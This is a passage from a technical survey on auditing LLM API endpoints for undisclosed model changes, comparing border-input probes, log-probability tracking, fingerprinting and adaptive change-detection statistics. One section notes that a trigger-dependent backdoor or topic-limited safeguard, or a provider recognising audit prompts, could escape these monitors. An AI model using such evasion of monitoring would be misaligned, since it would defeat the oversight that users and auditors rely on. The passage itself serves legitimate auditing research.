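To measure sensitivity, an experimenter needs changes of known size. Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to provide them. They make altered copies of an open-weight model, with each kind of alteration ranging from drastic to barely perceptible. Some copies are fine-tuned, on as little as a single example. Others are pruned, meaning a fraction of their weights is removed, or have random noise added to every weight.

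In their work on B3IT, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues applied an extended version to nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen test of a changed model scores higher than a test of the unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The costs below are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
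|---|---|---|
| B3IT | 0.90 | $2.2 |
| Nearest black-box rival, same budget | 0.61 | $2.2 |
| Nearest black-box rival, larger budget | 0.88 | $67 |

The experimenters compared B3IT with Gao and colleagues' text-comparison test, which they improved by running it at temperature zero. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 for models fine-tuned on a single example.

Using several probes also helped: five prompts sampled ten times each outperformed one prompt sampled fifty times, at the same cost. The theory suggests that this is because a given change may separate the probabilities of one prompt's tied tokens but leave another's nearly equal, so using several prompts reduces the risk of missing the change. When the tied tokens do separate, a few samples are enough to show it, and the rest would be more useful on other prompts. An auditor who doesn't know what change to expect should therefore be wary of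 relying on one prompt without evidence that it works better than the others.

An AUC of 0.9 is only a rough guide to how well a method works as an alarm, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including very loose ones, and an auditor who tests every hour can use only the strictest. Two methods with the same AUC can have very different detection delays at a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 queries. The AUC also depends on the mix of change sizes in the benchmark, where the noise ranges from levels that wreck the model to a standard deviation of $2^{-30}$. Comparisons between methods on the same copies are more trustworthy than the absolute figure.

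### When the choice of prompt hardly matters

Where the provider returns log-probabilities, an auditor doesn't need ties or a low temperature. In log-probability tracking, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, the auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log-probabilities of the five to twenty most likely tokens. The auditor averages each token's log-probability over several requests in each of two periods, then takes the mean absolute difference between the periods. Randomly reshuffling the records between periods shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

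On the original TinyChange, with five models and 290 altered copies, this method scored an AUC of 0.915 for 14 cents a year. A test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 for $332. Among sixteen prompts of different lengths, the shortest and longest differed by about one percentage point of AUC.

The value of choosing probes depends on what the auditor can see. Log-probabilities are continuous, and fine-tuning usually shifts all of a model's weights, so the change shows up on almost any prompt. Choosing well matters far more when the auditor sees only tokens, because most prompts then show no change and only a few show it clearly. But sixteen prompts are a small sample, and TinyChange contains no change confined to one topic. The letter "x" would presumably be a poor probe for such a change, whether the provider returned log-probabilities or only tokens.

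Even log-probability tracking had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. One step of LoRA changed a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, so $\epsilon$ can differ greatly between two changes that are both described as "one step of fine-tuning".

### What the methods found on live endpoints

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tested B3IT live by searching 93 endpoints, finding border inputs on 53, and monitoring those for 23 days. They detected eight persistent changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking, but the endpoints, dates and decision rules all differ, and eight events over three weeks are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

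One of the eight detections has firm corroboration. Together AI (2026), a company that serves open-weight models, records in its changelog that it began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on 29 January to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Two more detections concern DeepSeek-V3-0324 as served by Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues suggest that the other two companies may have made a similar swap. This evidence is only circumstantial, because Together AI's changelog does not cover other companies' servers. The other five detections have no outside support.

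Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. No provider has confirmed any of them, although Nebius AI told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same models, so random noise is unlikely to explain them. All but three of the 37 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the published weights don't change. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change in nearly seven endpoint-years.

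These results show that the methods can run cheaply on real services and catch at least one real replacement. There is too little ground truth to tell how many changes the methods missed, or how many of the unexplained alarms were false. TinyChange can be used to measure missed changes for small models and artificial changes, but an auditor would need cooperation from providers to measure either missed changes or false alarms on commercial endpoints.

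### Border inputs wear out

A border input is valuable because a small change in the model breaks the tie between its top tokens. If the model then returns the same token every time, the input has become an ordinary prompt, and at low temperature its sensitivity to the next change is close to zero.

Borrowing replacement border inputs from another model doesn't work. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints and measured how much being a border input on one raised a prompt's odds of being one on the other. The odds ratio was 2.40 for endpoints serving the same model through different providers, but only 1.07 for endpoints serving different models, barely above 1, which would mean no connection.

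Even the second figure, an odds ratio of 2.40, is modest. If 2% of all prompts are border inputs on a given endpoint, the share rises to a little under 5% among prompts that were border inputs at another provider, so about nineteen in twenty of those would still not be border inputs on the new endpoint. For a different model, the share rises only from 2% to about 2.1%. The true overlap is probably somewhat larger than the measured one, because the three-draw search misses a quarter of even ties and more of the uneven ones. Still, a list of border inputs from one endpoint gives the auditor only a slightly better starting point for a search on another.

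After a replacement like the one at Together AI, the auditor therefore has to search again and collect new baselines. This costs very little, since the initial stage cost less than half a cent per endpoint, but it takes many queries. Searching with 1,500 requests and then collecting 50 reference replies for each of five prompts would take nearly four months at fifteen queries a day. An auditor with a hard limit on queries would have to reserve some for rebuilding the pool, or accept a long period without sensitive probes.

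The new pool may not last either. Together AI withdrew Ministral-3-14B from its shared service on 25 February, less than four weeks after making it the replacement. Old border inputs can still be worth keeping, because if the provider reverses a faulty update, the old ties should reappear, and a few queries to the original pool would detect the reversal.

### One set of probes for every endpoint

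The alternative to tailoring prompts is to send every endpoint the same fixed ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes Stability Monitor, which does this, using 800 requests for each fingerprint of an endpoint. The system converts the first token of each reply into a vector, so that similar tokens lie close together, and measures the distance between the old and new sets of vectors for each prompt. It adds up these distances, calculates a p-value with a permutation test, and accumulates the evidence over successive fingerprints. When the evidence crosses a threshold, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline, and monitoring continues with the same prompts.

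The developers tested it on a model they ran themselves, and it raised no false alarms. It detected a switch from Qwen to Llama, an upgrade within the Qwen family, a change of inference software and a reduction in numerical precision, each at the next fingerprint. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. Most of these changes are coarser than a single step of fine-tuning, so the results don't show which approach is more sensitive.

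A B3IT check uses 15 requests, while one fingerprint from the shared set uses 800. With daily checks, B3IT saves enough requests within three days to run a complete new search and collect new baselines. Its tailored probes therefore use fewer queries overall unless the endpoint changes almost every time the auditor checks it. An auditor limited to 15 queries a day couldn't use the shared set in this form, because one fingerprint would take 53 days.

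In return for the extra queries, the auditor can compare providers of the same model and pick out the one that differs from the rest, since every endpoint answers the same prompts. On the model Kimi-K2-0905, Stability Monitor could identify the provider from its replies alone. Nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint in November 2025 triggered a change event, while the endpoint of Moonshot, which made the model, was stable throughout. *KBF* (2026), a method for auditing relays that pass requests on to somebody else's model, groups Stability Monitor with B3IT and log-probability tracking because all three compare an endpoint with its own past. Their alarms do work this way, but a shared set of prompts also allows comparisons between providers, which custom border inputs rule out.

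Combining the two seems attractive. The auditor could check a few border inputs every day and send the shared set of prompts only occasionally or after an alarm. The border inputs would detect a change early, and the shared set would provide a continuous record across replacements. The shared set would also cover the endpoints, about a fifth of them, where the search finds no border inputs.

### Sensitive to the wrong thing

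A tie is sensitive to weight changes in almost every direction, whether harmful or harmless. Border inputs are therefore useful to an auditor who can't foresee the change, but their alarms are hard to interpret.

Some detected changes were minor. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, Chauvin and colleagues saw the text of the likely tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* doesn't report any harm to users from the switch.

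People can also agree that a model has changed but disagree about how much the change matters. Together AI's policy page, *Deprecations*, classes the Mistral replacement as an upgrade within the "same lineage", for which it gives three days' notice. The policy rules out such a redirect if the new model behaves very differently from the old one. Chauvin calls the replacement an entirely different model. Even the policy page advises customers to test a replacement on their own traffic, because new models rarely behave identically. A collapsed tie can't settle this dispute, because it would look the same whether the new model were better, worse or equally good for a particular user.

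Chauvin argues that small changes are acceptable but that providers should disclose them so that users can check their own applications. Border inputs suit an auditor who enforces disclosure, because that auditor wants an alarm for any real change. An auditor who tolerates harmless changes would find many of the same alarms a nuisance.

More seriously, a probe that reacts to tiny changes in the weights can also miss a large change in behaviour if the cause lies elsewhere. Chauvin and colleagues describe a provider that shortens replies at busy times by adjusting when the model stops, which leaves the first token unchanged. They consider such changes rare, but a safeguard that applies only to certain topics, or a backdoor that needs a trigger, would also leave the response to a one-token prompt unchanged. Lowering the temperature can't help, because that prompt gives no signal to amplify.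 To detect these changes, the auditor has to send prompts that elicit the changed behaviour. If the border inputs show no change, that is therefore weak evidence that nothing important has happened, particularly if the provider can recognise such unusual prompts.

The principle behind border inputs also applies to behaviour that matters, such as refusals. A small change in the refusal policy should show up sooner on requests that the model refuses about half of the time than on requests that it always accepts. NinjaHawk's exam questions apply the same principle to accuracy, but they failed to separate two versions of Opus, which shows how much weaker the effect is without a sharp tie at low temperature.

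## How much can be gained by choosing probes adaptively

An auditor who knew which probe a change would affect could send only that one. Real auditors don't know this, so some of their queries go to probes that the change doesn't affect. A good policy wastes fewer queries, but no policy can reduce the detection delay below a certain limit.

### The limit on any policy

Let $D_a$ be the information per query that probe $a$ provides about the change that actually happens. Veeravalli and colleagues prove that if a procedure's mean time to false alarm is at least $\gamma$, its worst-case delay is at least

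$$\frac{\log\gamma}{\max_a D_a}\,(1+o(1)),$$

where $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ grows. If the best probe in the pool moves from 50% to 90% and $\gamma$ is 10,000, the limit is about 25 queries. It applies however the auditor uses past replies, and randomising the choice doesn't help. Chaudhuri, Fellouris and Tajer (2024), in *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data*, prove a matching result for an observer who samples several sources at each step. The most informative set of sources then takes the place of the best single one.

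The proof uses a change-of-measure argument, which evaluates one procedure under two probability distributions, one where the model never changes and one where it changes before the first query. Gopalan and colleagues fix a horizon of $m$ queries and allow a false alarm before query $m$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If the procedure has less than an even chance of raising an alarm before query $m$ when the model has changed, its average delay is at least $m/2$. Otherwise, the probability of an alarm before query $m$ is at least 1/2 with the change and at most $\alpha$ without it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between those two probabilities is at least $\tfrac12\log\frac{1}{4\alpha}$, which is 3.9 nats when $\alpha$ is 1 in 10,000.

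Whether the alarm came early is only a summary of the record of probes and replies. Summarising data can't create divergence (the data-processing inequality), so the full records must differ by at least 3.9 nats too. The policy's choices add nothing to that difference, because the same past replies lead to the same next probe, or the same odds for it, whether or not the model has changed. All the divergence therefore comes from the replies, and each reply to probe $a$ adds $D_a$ on average. If the auditor sends probe $a$ a total of $N_a$ times and raises the alarm after $T$ queries,

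$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1}{4\alpha}\;\le\;\sum_a \mathbb{E}[N_a]\,D_a\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[T]\,\max_a D_a,$$

with both expectations taken for the changed model. Dividing by $\max_a D_a$ gives the limit, up to a constant. To get the full $\log\gamma$, Veeravalli and colleagues show that the total score after $n$ queries is unlikely to exceed $n\max_a D_a$ by any fixed percentage once $n$ is large.

An auditor reaches the limit by always sending the probe most sensitive to the coming change and running a CUSUM on the replies. Gopalan and colleagues call this imaginary auditor the oracle. It knows in advance which probe to send, but not when the change will happen.

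### What the auditor can learn before the change

Suppose that exactly one probe in the pool will react to the next change. Until the changepoint, every reply follows its baseline, so the replies are equally probable whichever probe will react. By Bayes' rule, the auditor's beliefs about which probe will react therefore don't change during this period. Xu, Mei and Moustakides, in *Optimum Multi-Stream Sequential Change-Point Detection with Sampling Control*, call this a major difference from the multi-armed bandit, and add that data from unaffected streams provide no useful information about the affected one.

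An auditor can identify a sensitive probe from prior knowledge or from early signs of a change already under way, but not from routine monitoring before the change.

Prior knowledge can come from theory, past changes or simulated changes. The clearest example of theory is border inputs, where two tokens are nearly tied. Baseline replies reveal the tie, but inferring that these inputs are sensitive requires a theorem about small changes to the weights. Past changes are a weaker guide, because successive upgrades of Llama and Qwen lowered performance on different subjects. Simulated variants, such as the altered copies in TinyChange, cover only the kinds of change that somebody thought to simulate.

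Prior knowledge can save many queries. If it narrows twenty candidate probes to five, an auditor who rotates through them needs a quarter as many queries. But if the one probe that reveals the change is among the fifteen discarded, the auditor will never detect it.

Early signs appear only after the changepoint. Five As in a row from the probe that moves from 50% to 90% As are 19 times as likely after the change as before it. This is enough evidence to justify sending the same probe again, because a wrong guess wastes only a query or two, but it is far too weak for an alarm, since an unchanged probe gives five As in a row once in 32 attempts. In Bortolato's audit of a language-model API, the auditor similarly chooses among requests for random digits, colours or coin flips "from the bets won so far".

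An auditor who uses a standard bandit algorithm without allowing for the changepoint can do worse than one who learns nothing. *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) treats each reply's log-likelihood ratio as the reward for sending that probe. The best probe has the highest average reward after the change, but before the change all the averages are negative and the most sensitive probes tend to have the lowest. The probe built to detect a shift to 90% averages −0.511 per reply before the change, while one built for a shift to 55% averages −0.005. A standard bandit algorithm would therefore settle on the second probe, which is nearly useless, and still be sending it when the model changed. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues make their policy discard what it has learned at regular intervals.

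### Twenty probes, one of which reacts

Suppose a pool contains twenty probes, and the model initially answers A to each of them 50% of the time. The change raises this rate to 90% for one probe and does not affect the other nineteen. The auditor knows all this except which probe will be affected and when. The oracle again needs about 25 queries to detect the change.

An auditor without this knowledge could rotate through the pool. Adding all the scores into a single CUSUM would fail, because after the change the nineteen unaffected probes still average −0.511 and the affected one averages +0.368, so the total falls by 0.467 per query on average. The auditor therefore needs a separate CUSUM for each probe.

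An auditor who sends one probe at a time can run twenty CUSUMs at the same threshold as one. Each CUSUM receives a twentieth of the queries, so it gives false alarms a twentieth as often, which cancels out the effect of having twenty. Huang and colleagues prove that a threshold of $\log\gamma$ is enough, which is 9.2 for the target of 10,000. The rotating auditor then needs about 500 queries, or 33 days, to detect the change. A more cautious correction, a union bound like the one Gopalan and colleagues use, would multiply the target by twenty, raising the threshold to 12.2 and the delay to about 660 queries, or 44 days.

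Rotation wastes most of its queries because it returns to each probe on a fixed schedule, regardless of how the model last replied to it. Xu and colleagues analyse a rule that instead keeps sending one probe until its sum falls to zero or below, then moves on to the next. In this example, the rule takes about 2.4 queries on average to rule out an unaffected probe. It also rules out the affected probe by mistake about a third of the time, and the auditor then has to go through the pool again. By their formula, searching adds at most about 68 queries, for a total of at most about 93.

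| Auditor | Delay in queries | Delay at 15 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 25 | under 2 days |
| Searches one probe at a time (worst case) | 93 | about 6 days |
| Rotates through the pool | 500 | 33 days |
| Rotates, with the cautious threshold | 660 | 44 days |

An auditor who doesn't know which probe will reveal the change can therefore still get most of the possible gain. Searching takes few queries here because the shift is large and the auditor knows what it would look like.

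Simulations by Gopalan and colleagues show the same gap between the oracle and uniform random sampling. With ten locations to watch, the oracle took 30 steps on average and random sampling took 306. With twenty, they took 31 and 616.

### When choosing gains little

An auditor who divides queries equally among the probes gets the pool's average information per query, while an oracle that knows the best probe in advance gets the maximum. To first order, adaptive choice can gain at most the ratio of the maximum to the average. This ratio is 20 when only one of twenty probes reacts, but 2 when ten react equally, in which case even perfect foresight saves at most about 25 queries.

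If all twenty probes move to 90%, the ratio is 1 and adaptive choice gains nothing. The auditor can rotate through the probes, add every score into one CUSUM and raise the alarm after about 25 queries, the same as the oracle. With a separate tally for each probe, the alarm would take hundreds of queries, because each tally would receive only one query in twenty. The choice of statistic can therefore matter as much as the choice of probe, and the right statistic depends on how many probes will react.

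Chaudhuri and colleagues show that the auditor can often avoid this dilemma. They study the same rule of staying with a probe while its sum is positive, and prove that it reaches the limit to first order if only one probe reacts or if all the affected probes react equally strongly. In both cases, the auditor only needs to find a probe that reacts, because learning which probe is best gains nothing to first order.

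Learning which probes are better can also take more queries than it saves. Suppose that ten of the twenty probes move to 90% and the other ten to 85%. An auditor who rotates through them all, with one CUSUM built for a shift to 87.5%, needs about 29 queries. The oracle needs 25, so knowing the better half saves about four queries. But the replies of a 90% probe and an 85% probe are so alike that it takes about 275 replies from a single probe to tell which kind it is at odds of 20 to 1. The auditor should not try to find out, because the alarm would be raised long before then.

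Adaptive choice helps most when a change strongly affects a few probes and hardly affects the rest, as with a safeguard restricted to one topic, and least when almost any prompt would reveal the change, as in log-probability tracking.

### Do the limits hold at realistic false-alarm rates?

The limit is a first-order result, so it omits every part of the delay that grows more slowly than $\log\gamma$. An auditor who accepts one false alarm in 10,000 queries might reasonably doubt that it applies.

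The oracle's delay of 25 queries is a good estimate of what it can achieve, but somewhat too high to be a strict minimum at this false-alarm rate. When only one probe reacts, the replies to the others are irrelevant, so the oracle faces an ordinary single-stream problem. The CUSUM is exactly optimal for that problem at every false-alarm rate if its threshold is set to give exactly that rate. Halme and Koivunen (2026) note in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that finding this threshold usually takes simulation, because $e^b$ is only a lower bound on the mean time to false alarm. For the probe that moves from 50% to 90%, a standard approximation gives a threshold near 7.7 instead of 9.2, which cuts the oracle's delay to about 20 queries. A lower threshold also helps the rotating auditor, which then needs about 400 queries, so the ratio is still about 20.

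Bounds that hold at any false-alarm rate are much looser. The theorem by Gopalan and colleagues has a factor of 1/20 in front of the logarithm, so with $\alpha$ at 1 in 10,000 it guarantees only that the delay in this example is at least 1.25 queries. Keeping the constants from the proof above raises that minimum to about 11 if the horizon $m$ is long.

The objection is much stronger against the claim that adaptive policies match the oracle. Xu and colleagues prove that their rule's delay exceeds the oracle's by at most a constant that doesn't depend on $\gamma$, which is a stronger guarantee than first-order optimality. But with twenty probes and a $\log\gamma$ of 9.2, that constant is about 68 queries, while the oracle's whole delay is 25. The delay from searching grows with the number of probes, whereas the oracle's delay grows with $\log\gamma$. For the search to add less than a tenth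 to the delay, the mean time to false alarm, $\gamma$, would have to be about $10^{109}$ queries.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee is even further from practical use. Their proof requires the interval between restarts to grow without limit while remaining much shorter than $\log\gamma$, which is 9.2 queries in this example and too few to try each of the twenty probes once. Their delay formula also subtracts a penalty for learning from the information gathered in each interval. With these twenty probes, the difference is positive only when the interval exceeds about 8,700 queries, or more than a year and a half of monitoring. The policy may do far better than its guarantee, and it beat rotation in their simulations with ten channels and short intervals.

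All these figures assume that the auditor knows how each probe would react if the change affected it. Without that knowledge, the lower-order terms grow. Halme and Koivunen give a bound for an observer who sees every stream at every step but doesn't know the size of the change in any of them. In place of $\log\gamma$, the worst case has

$$\log\gamma+\frac{K}{2}\log\log\gamma+O(1),$$

where $K$ is the number of streams. With twenty streams and $\gamma$ at 10,000, the first term is 9.2 and the supposedly minor one is 22. The first becomes the larger only when $\gamma$ exceeds about $3\times10^{15}$. An auditor who sees one reply at a time has less to go on than this observer.

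Methods for changes of unknown size also have weaker guarantees. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) allows one stream's mean to shift by any amount, but proves only approximate first-order optimality. *FAST* (2026) gives a policy whose delay is within a constant factor of the limit.

In the twenty-probe example, the twentyfold gain requires already knowing the right probe, as the oracle does. An auditor who has to search for it can expect about a fivefold gain, and only if a shift to 90% is the right change to look for.

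## Policies for choosing the next probe

In the twenty-probe example, an auditor can find the sensitive probe without a learning algorithm by repeating each probe only while its replies suggest a change. Other policies estimate what has changed, explore at random or restart at intervals, mainly to handle changes that affect several probes unequally.

### Staying with a probe until its sum reaches zero

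Xu and colleagues analyse a rule in which the auditor keeps sending one probe until its sum reaches the threshold or falls to zero. If the sum falls to zero, the auditor starts a new sum with the next probe on the list. Veeravalli and colleagues call this rule the greedy algorithm and cite a version from 1996.

Before the change, the auditor cycles through all twenty probes in about 48 queries, which takes roughly three days at fifteen queries a day. The auditor has to know how each probe's replies would shift if the change affected it, but doesn't need to guess how many probes the change would affect.

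The greedy rule is no longer first-order optimal when several probes react unequally, because the auditor stays with any probe whose sum remains positive, even if another would raise the alarm much sooner. Suppose the change moves one probe from 50% to 90% and nine others from 50% to 60%. On each visit to a 60% probe, the sum has about a one-in-seven chance of never returning to zero. Because there are nine of these probes, the auditor settles on one of them about 60% of the time and then needs about 460 queries to reach the threshold. The average delay is around 300 queries, compared with 25 for the oracle.

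Huang and colleagues simulated an even more uneven change across ten data streams. In the Gaussian version, one stream shifted by one standard deviation and two shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, so each weak stream carried a hundredth as much information per observation as the strong one. An observer who settled on a weak stream could miss the strong one for a long time, and the greedy rule took longer on average to detect the change than even plain rotation.

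### Epsilon-greedy change detection

Gopalan and colleagues designed a policy that tries to learn what has changed. The auditor first draws up a finite list of scenarios, each of which specifies which probes would change and what their new distributions would be. Every scenario gets two CUSUMs, one for exploration and one for exploitation. The auditor then repeats these steps:

1. With a fixed probability $\epsilon$, send a probe chosen at random, and use the reply to update the exploration sums.
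2. Otherwise, take the scenario with the highest exploration sum, send the probe that would be most informative if that scenario were true, and use the reply to update the exploitation sums.
3. Raise the alarm when any exploitation sum reaches the threshold $\log\beta$.

Separating the two kinds of reply makes the proof easier, because the random choices don't depend on anything the auditor has already seen.

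To keep the probability of a false alarm before query $m$ below $\alpha$, the auditor sets $\beta$ to $m/\alpha$ times the number of scenarios. With twenty scenarios, $m$ at 1,000 and $\alpha$ at 10%, the threshold is 12.2. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the average delay is then at most

$$\frac{8\log\beta}{(1-\epsilon)\max_a D_a}$$

plus the time needed to learn which scenario is true. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, this expression comes to about 330 queries in the twenty-probe example, ten times what the oracle needs at the same threshold. The bound on the learning time is looser still. When one of $d$ data streams changes, it grows with the fifth power of $d$, although Gopalan and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise it.

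The policy does much better in simulations than these bounds suggest. Gopalan and colleagues simulated 25 locations with Gaussian noise, raised the mean at one of them after 40 steps, and set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Over 5,000 runs, the oracle took an average of 31 steps to detect the change, the epsilon-greedy policy took 253, and uniform random sampling took 764. A variant that estimates the scenario from all the replies, instead of only the exploratory ones, took 191.

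These figures probably overstate the gain at an ordinary false-alarm rate. At the simulated noise level, each observation of the changed location provides one nat on average, so the oracle's 31 steps imply a threshold near 30. For a single CUSUM, that threshold gives a mean time to false alarm of at least $10^{13}$ queries. About 39 of the 253 steps go to exploiting the right location, and most of the other 214 go to finding it. Lowering the threshold to 9.2 would cut the exploitation to about 12 steps but would not shorten the search, so the total would still be about 226, compared with about 230 for uniform sampling. The threefold advantage would therefore disappear, although the variant that learns from all replies would still save more than a quarter of the queries.

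A broad change is easier to find. In another simulation, the change covered five neighbouring locations and the observer could combine five neighbours in one measurement, so even a measurement that only partly overlapped the change was informative. With 25 locations, the all-replies variant took 80 steps, compared with 51 for the oracle and 310 for uniform sampling.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested the policy on recordings of four industrial machines, one of which developed a fault. They trained a neural network on each machine's normal sound and monitored its error in reconstructing new recordings. The policy detected the fault nearly as quickly as the oracle, while uniform sampling was slower and more erratic. This was a fairly easy test, because there were only four machines to search and the reconstruction error more than doubled on the faulty one.

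### Windowed Chernoff-CuSum

Veeravalli and colleagues named their policy after Herman Chernoff, who proposed in 1959 that an experimenter should choose each experiment as if the current best estimate were true. It also needs a finite list of scenarios, but the auditor keeps only one CUSUM and estimates the scenario from the last $w$ replies:

1. For the first $w$ queries, choose probes at random.
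2. After that, find the scenario that makes the last $w$ replies most probable, and send the probe that would be most informative if it were true.
3. At a few scheduled times, at most $q$ in each window, send a random probe instead.
4. Score each reply after the first $w$ with the likelihood ratio for the estimated scenario, add the score to the CUSUM, and raise the alarm at $\log\gamma$.

The auditor makes each estimate before seeing the reply it is used to score, so a threshold of $\log\gamma$ is enough. With the window, replies from before the change drop out of the estimate after $w$ queries.

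In the twenty-probe example, the most likely scenario is the one whose probe has the highest total score in the window. If a probe returns a B on its first try, its total falls below zero, which is the total for any probe the auditor hasn't sent recently. The auditor then switches to another probe, much as under the greedy rule. The two policies differ more when a change affects several probes unequally, because the estimate can then point to a stronger probe than the current one.

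Veeravalli and colleagues prove that the policy is first-order optimal for every scenario on the list. The proof requires $w$ and $q$ to grow as false alarms become rarer, with $q$ growing more slowly than $w$, and $w$ more slowly than $\log\gamma$. The share of queries used for random exploration then shrinks towards zero. Every scenario must also change the replies to at least one probe, and any two scenarios must produce different replies to at least one probe.

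In the simulation, a change shifted two of ten Gaussian streams by 0.5 and a third by 1. The observer considered all 1,023 possible sets of affected streams, used a window of 10 or 20, and made one random choice per window. The target for the mean time to false alarm ranged from 10 to $10^{16}$. With either window, the observer's average delay was shorter than that of a greedy observer on a random stream when the change came. At the highest targets, the window of 20 gave a shorter delay than the window of 10, close to that of a greedy observer already on the best stream.

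However, the simulated change came at the first step, so the experiment didn't test how well the estimate recovers from replies received before a change. The result also depended on how ties were broken, which the theory doesn't specify. Several streams often tied for the most informative, and choosing the one with the highest recent average worked much better than choosing among them at random.

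### The dispute over epsilon-greedy detection

Veeravalli and colleagues raise several objections to the epsilon-greedy paper by Gopalan and colleagues. The first is that an auditor could satisfy the paper's false-alarm criterion by waiting until query $m$ to raise an alarm. Gopalan and colleagues cite Tze Leung Lai to justify the criterion, but Lai's version limits the probability of a false alarm in every stretch of $m$ queries.

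The appendix to the epsilon-greedy paper partly answers this objection. It extends the lower bound on detection delay to a change at any time, for procedures that are unlikely to raise a false alarm in the $m$ queries starting at that time. This closes the loophole in the lower bound, but the policy's own false-alarm guarantee still covers only the first $m$ queries. In practice the policy doesn't rely on the loophole. Its exploitation sums are ordinary CUSUMs, so by the usual argument its mean time to false alarm is at least $m/\alpha$, or 10,000 queries with the settings above.

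A requirement on the mean time to false alarm also has a weakness, since it allows procedures that often raise false alarms early. For example, a procedure that raises a false alarm immediately half of the time and otherwise after 20,000 queries has a mean of 10,000 queries, but few auditors would want to use it. Lai's criterion rules out such a procedure and suits an auditor who wants the same protection in every month of monitoring.

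The constants in the epsilon-greedy paper are loose, as Veeravalli and colleagues say. The upper bound on the delay exceeds the lower bound by a factor of more than 160, or 200 if $\epsilon$ is 0.2, and the appendix does not narrow the gap. First-order optimality would require this ratio to tend to 1. Much of the gap comes from the proof, since the simulated delay of 253 steps is about eight times the oracle's.

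They also object that a constant rate of exploration multiplies the delay by roughly $1/(1-\epsilon)$, however rare false alarms become. This rules out first-order optimality, but with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 it adds only about six queries to the 25 that the oracle needs. Searching for the right probe takes far longer, and a lower rate of exploration would slow the search further.

The last objection, which Huang and colleagues repeat, is that replies from before the change can bias the estimate, so that later changes take longer to detect. How serious this is depends on how one measures delay. Each exploration sum resets at zero and drifts downwards before the change, so a wrong scenario has a head start of at most one nat on average, however long monitoring has lasted. Gopalan and colleagues accordingly found that the average delay hardly depended on when the change came. Lorden's measure, however,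 uses the worst possible history, and a longer history can contain a longer run of misleading replies, so by that measure the delay of the epsilon-greedy policy grows without limit.

### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Zhang and Mei combined it with a relative of the CUSUM called the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which the auditor updates by adding one and then multiplying by the likelihood ratio of the new reply:

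$$R_n=(R_{n-1}+1)\,\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}.$$

Each time the auditor doesn't send a probe, that probe's likelihood ratio counts as 1, so its statistic rises by one. A neglected probe therefore looks more and more suspicious until the auditor returns to it, so the policy needs no separate rule for exploration.

Gopalan and colleagues object that this policy has little theory behind it. Zhang and Mei argue that a high enough threshold controls false alarms and that the policy eventually finds the affected streams, but they give no bound on the delay. It is also unclear how the policy compares with others. Gopalan and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it couldn't handle many of their structured changes, and Huang and colleagues didn't test it either.

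Huang and colleagues adapted another bandit method, the upper confidence bound, with log-likelihood ratios as the rewards. The auditor always sends the probe with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{4v\log W}{N_a}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward from probe $a$, $N_a$ is the number of times the auditor has sent it, and $v$ measures how widely the rewards vary. The square root is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the auditor learns more about a probe. After every $W$ queries, the auditor resets the averages and counts but keeps the detection statistic. One version puts all the scores into a single CUSUM, and the other keeps a separate CUSUM for each probe.

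Both versions are first-order optimal for any set of affected probes, even if the probes react unequally, as long as $W$ grows more slowly than $\log\gamma$. They also need less computation than Windowed Chernoff-CuSum when any combination of probes could change. With twenty probes, Windowed Chernoff-CuSum would have to compare 1,048,575 scenarios at every step, whereas the upper-confidence-bound auditor needs only twenty averages.

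In the simulations with one strong and two weak shifts, both versions had shorter delays than Windowed Chernoff-CuSum, rotation and the greedy rule at the same mean time to false alarm. Huang and colleagues averaged over 200,000 runs and found the same order for several kinds of data. But every comparison used the same pattern of change, which was chosen to be hard for the greedy rule, so the results don't show whether confidence bounds beat the greedy rule when only one probe reacts.

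### When the size of the change is unknown

An auditor who doesn't know how large a shift to expect can design the test for the smallest one worth detecting. Suppose the share starts at 50% and any rise to 70% or more matters. The rise to 70% is the hardest of these to detect, and statisticians call it the least favourable. A CUSUM built for this rise detects it after about 112 queries. If the share rises to 90%, the same CUSUM takes 37 queries, only 12 more than one built for the larger shift.

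The auditor can also plan for the worst case by choosing the fixed mix of probes that provides the most information about the scenario that is hardest to detect. If any one of twenty probes might be the only one to react, this mix gives each probe an equal share of the queries, which amounts to rotation and has a delay of 500 queries. Because the mix is fixed in advance, the auditor gives up the gain from reacting to the replies.

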